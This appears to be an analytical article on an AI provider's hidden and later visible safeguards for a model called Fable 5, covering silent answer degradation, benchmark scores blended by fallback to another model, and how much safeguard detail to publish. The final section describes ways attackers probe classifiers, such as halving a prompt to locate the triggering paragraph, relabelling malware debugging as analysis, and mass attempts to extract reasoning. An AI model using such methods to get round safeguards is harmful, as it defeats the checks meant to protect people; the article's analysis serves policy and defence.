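Some people objected to the secrecy more than to the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi considers it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using Fable to build frontier models, but calls the original policy a serious mistake. Researchers who see a refusal can turn to another model, but those who unknowingly get a weakened answer may waste days on it or wrongly conclude that a good idea does not work. They also cannot report that the classifier flagged them by mistake,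 because they don't know it flagged them.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week and that the API would return a reason. Anthropic explained that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so they take time to make robust. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false positives.

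If that is right, the change had a downside for legitimate users. Anthropic told Goldman that these users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But the claim that the hidden version made few mistakes is hard to check, because the people it affected did not know they were affected.

On 11 June, Anthropic published a revised system card with the visible fallback. One section still describes the earlier safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it on national security grounds, saying it did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips. The system card gives a different reason, the pace of AI development.

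Press accounts disagree about what the hidden safeguard did. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a quiet switch to a weaker model, as does Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly degraded answers to suspected distillation attempts. The original wording contradicts both accounts, because it ruled out a fallback to another model and listed distillation among the visible safeguards. Goldman's account matches the original.

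The hidden limits could have affected at most about three days of public use, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's statements do not include the number of answers the limits weakened.

### Benchmark scores from two models

Fallbacks also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Suppose Fable takes a test of 100 questions and its classifiers block 20 of them. Fable answers 64 of the other 80 correctly, and Opus would answer 10 of the blocked 20 correctly. The score is 64% if refusals count as failures, 74% if Opus answers the blocked questions and 80% if the tester leaves them out.

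Artificial Analysis, the company that ranks AI models, labels its result for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, reports that this combination scored four points higher on the company's main index than the next-best model, Opus 4.8. Readers can see from the label that the score belongs to two models. The score is useful to a customer who has set up the same fallback, but a developer without one should expect a lower score.

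A score for Mythos avoids this problem, but most customers cannot buy Mythos. Anthropic's system card reports some results for Mythos, some for Fable and some for both. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable 80%. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, but the card has no score for Fable. At the time, Fable passed most biology requests to Opus, so a Fable customer should have expected a result closer to 40%.

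The system card's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, are more informative because they include the share of attempts that fell back.

| System | Score | Attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | None |
| Fable 5 with fallback | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | None |

Mythos scored 5.3 points higher than Opus, but Fable scored only 1.6 points higher than Opus, even though it finished 79% of its attempts without falling back to Opus. If Opus trailed Mythos by the same margin on every task, the fallbacks should have lowered Fable's score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3), but Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos. The classifiers may have blocked the tasks on which Mythos had its largest lead, or switching models partway through an attempt may have lowered Fable's score. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since each score has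 a margin of error of roughly three points.

Testers can track fallbacks with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating AI models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refusal that the tester has not planned for typically scores zero and looks like a real failure. One setting makes Inspect report refusals as errors instead. If the tester has turned on fallback, Inspect records which model answered and how many requests the substitute handled, including later messages that went straight to it.

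UK AISI says that a fallback response does not give the category of the block, but Anthropic's developer guide shows the category in the handoff marker. The institute may be describing an earlier version of the API. The category helps testers see whether Fable lost points because of blocks on security tasks or on prompts that accidentally asked for the model's reasoning.

### How much detail should providers publish?

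The main argument for withholding detail is that attackers learn from it. Suppose one paragraph in a prompt of 1,024 paragraphs triggers the classifier. An attacker who can see when a prompt is blocked can find that paragraph in ten tests by repeatedly halving the text that might contain it. A category label also shows which subject to disguise. If the provider instead weakens the answer without saying so, the attacker has to judge the quality of each reply, which is slower and less reliable.

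Detailed rules can help attackers too. Anthropic's cyber rules allow users to take malware apart but not to debug it, which gives a criminal a reason to present debugging as analysis. Knowing the rule is not enough to get past the classifier, because it can still recognise the debugged code in the answer.

Attackers can also find the limits by experiment, as did the company that tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Legitimate users have less time to experiment and lose more from secrecy. With published rules, a biology team can choose Opus 5 in advance and avoid paying for blocked requests. The shop whose email template triggered the reasoning classifier can fix the template because Anthropic lists the field names that cause the problem.

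Outsiders also need to know the screening rules to check a provider's error rates. Anthropic accepted the broader principle of transparency in its June apology, telling users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

A provider can publish lists of restricted tasks and tell users when they are blocked, which mainly helps ordinary users, while keeping private the exact thresholds and unfixed jailbreaks that would mainly help attackers. Anthropic's cyber rules follow this division fairly well. OpenAI's examples for Astra are less clear, because they restrict large-scale searches for software flaws without defining "large-scale".

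False positive rates for each subject seem safe to publish, because they don't show an attacker how to word a request. Rates of missed attacks are more sensitive, since attackers could use them to find the subject with the weakest screening.
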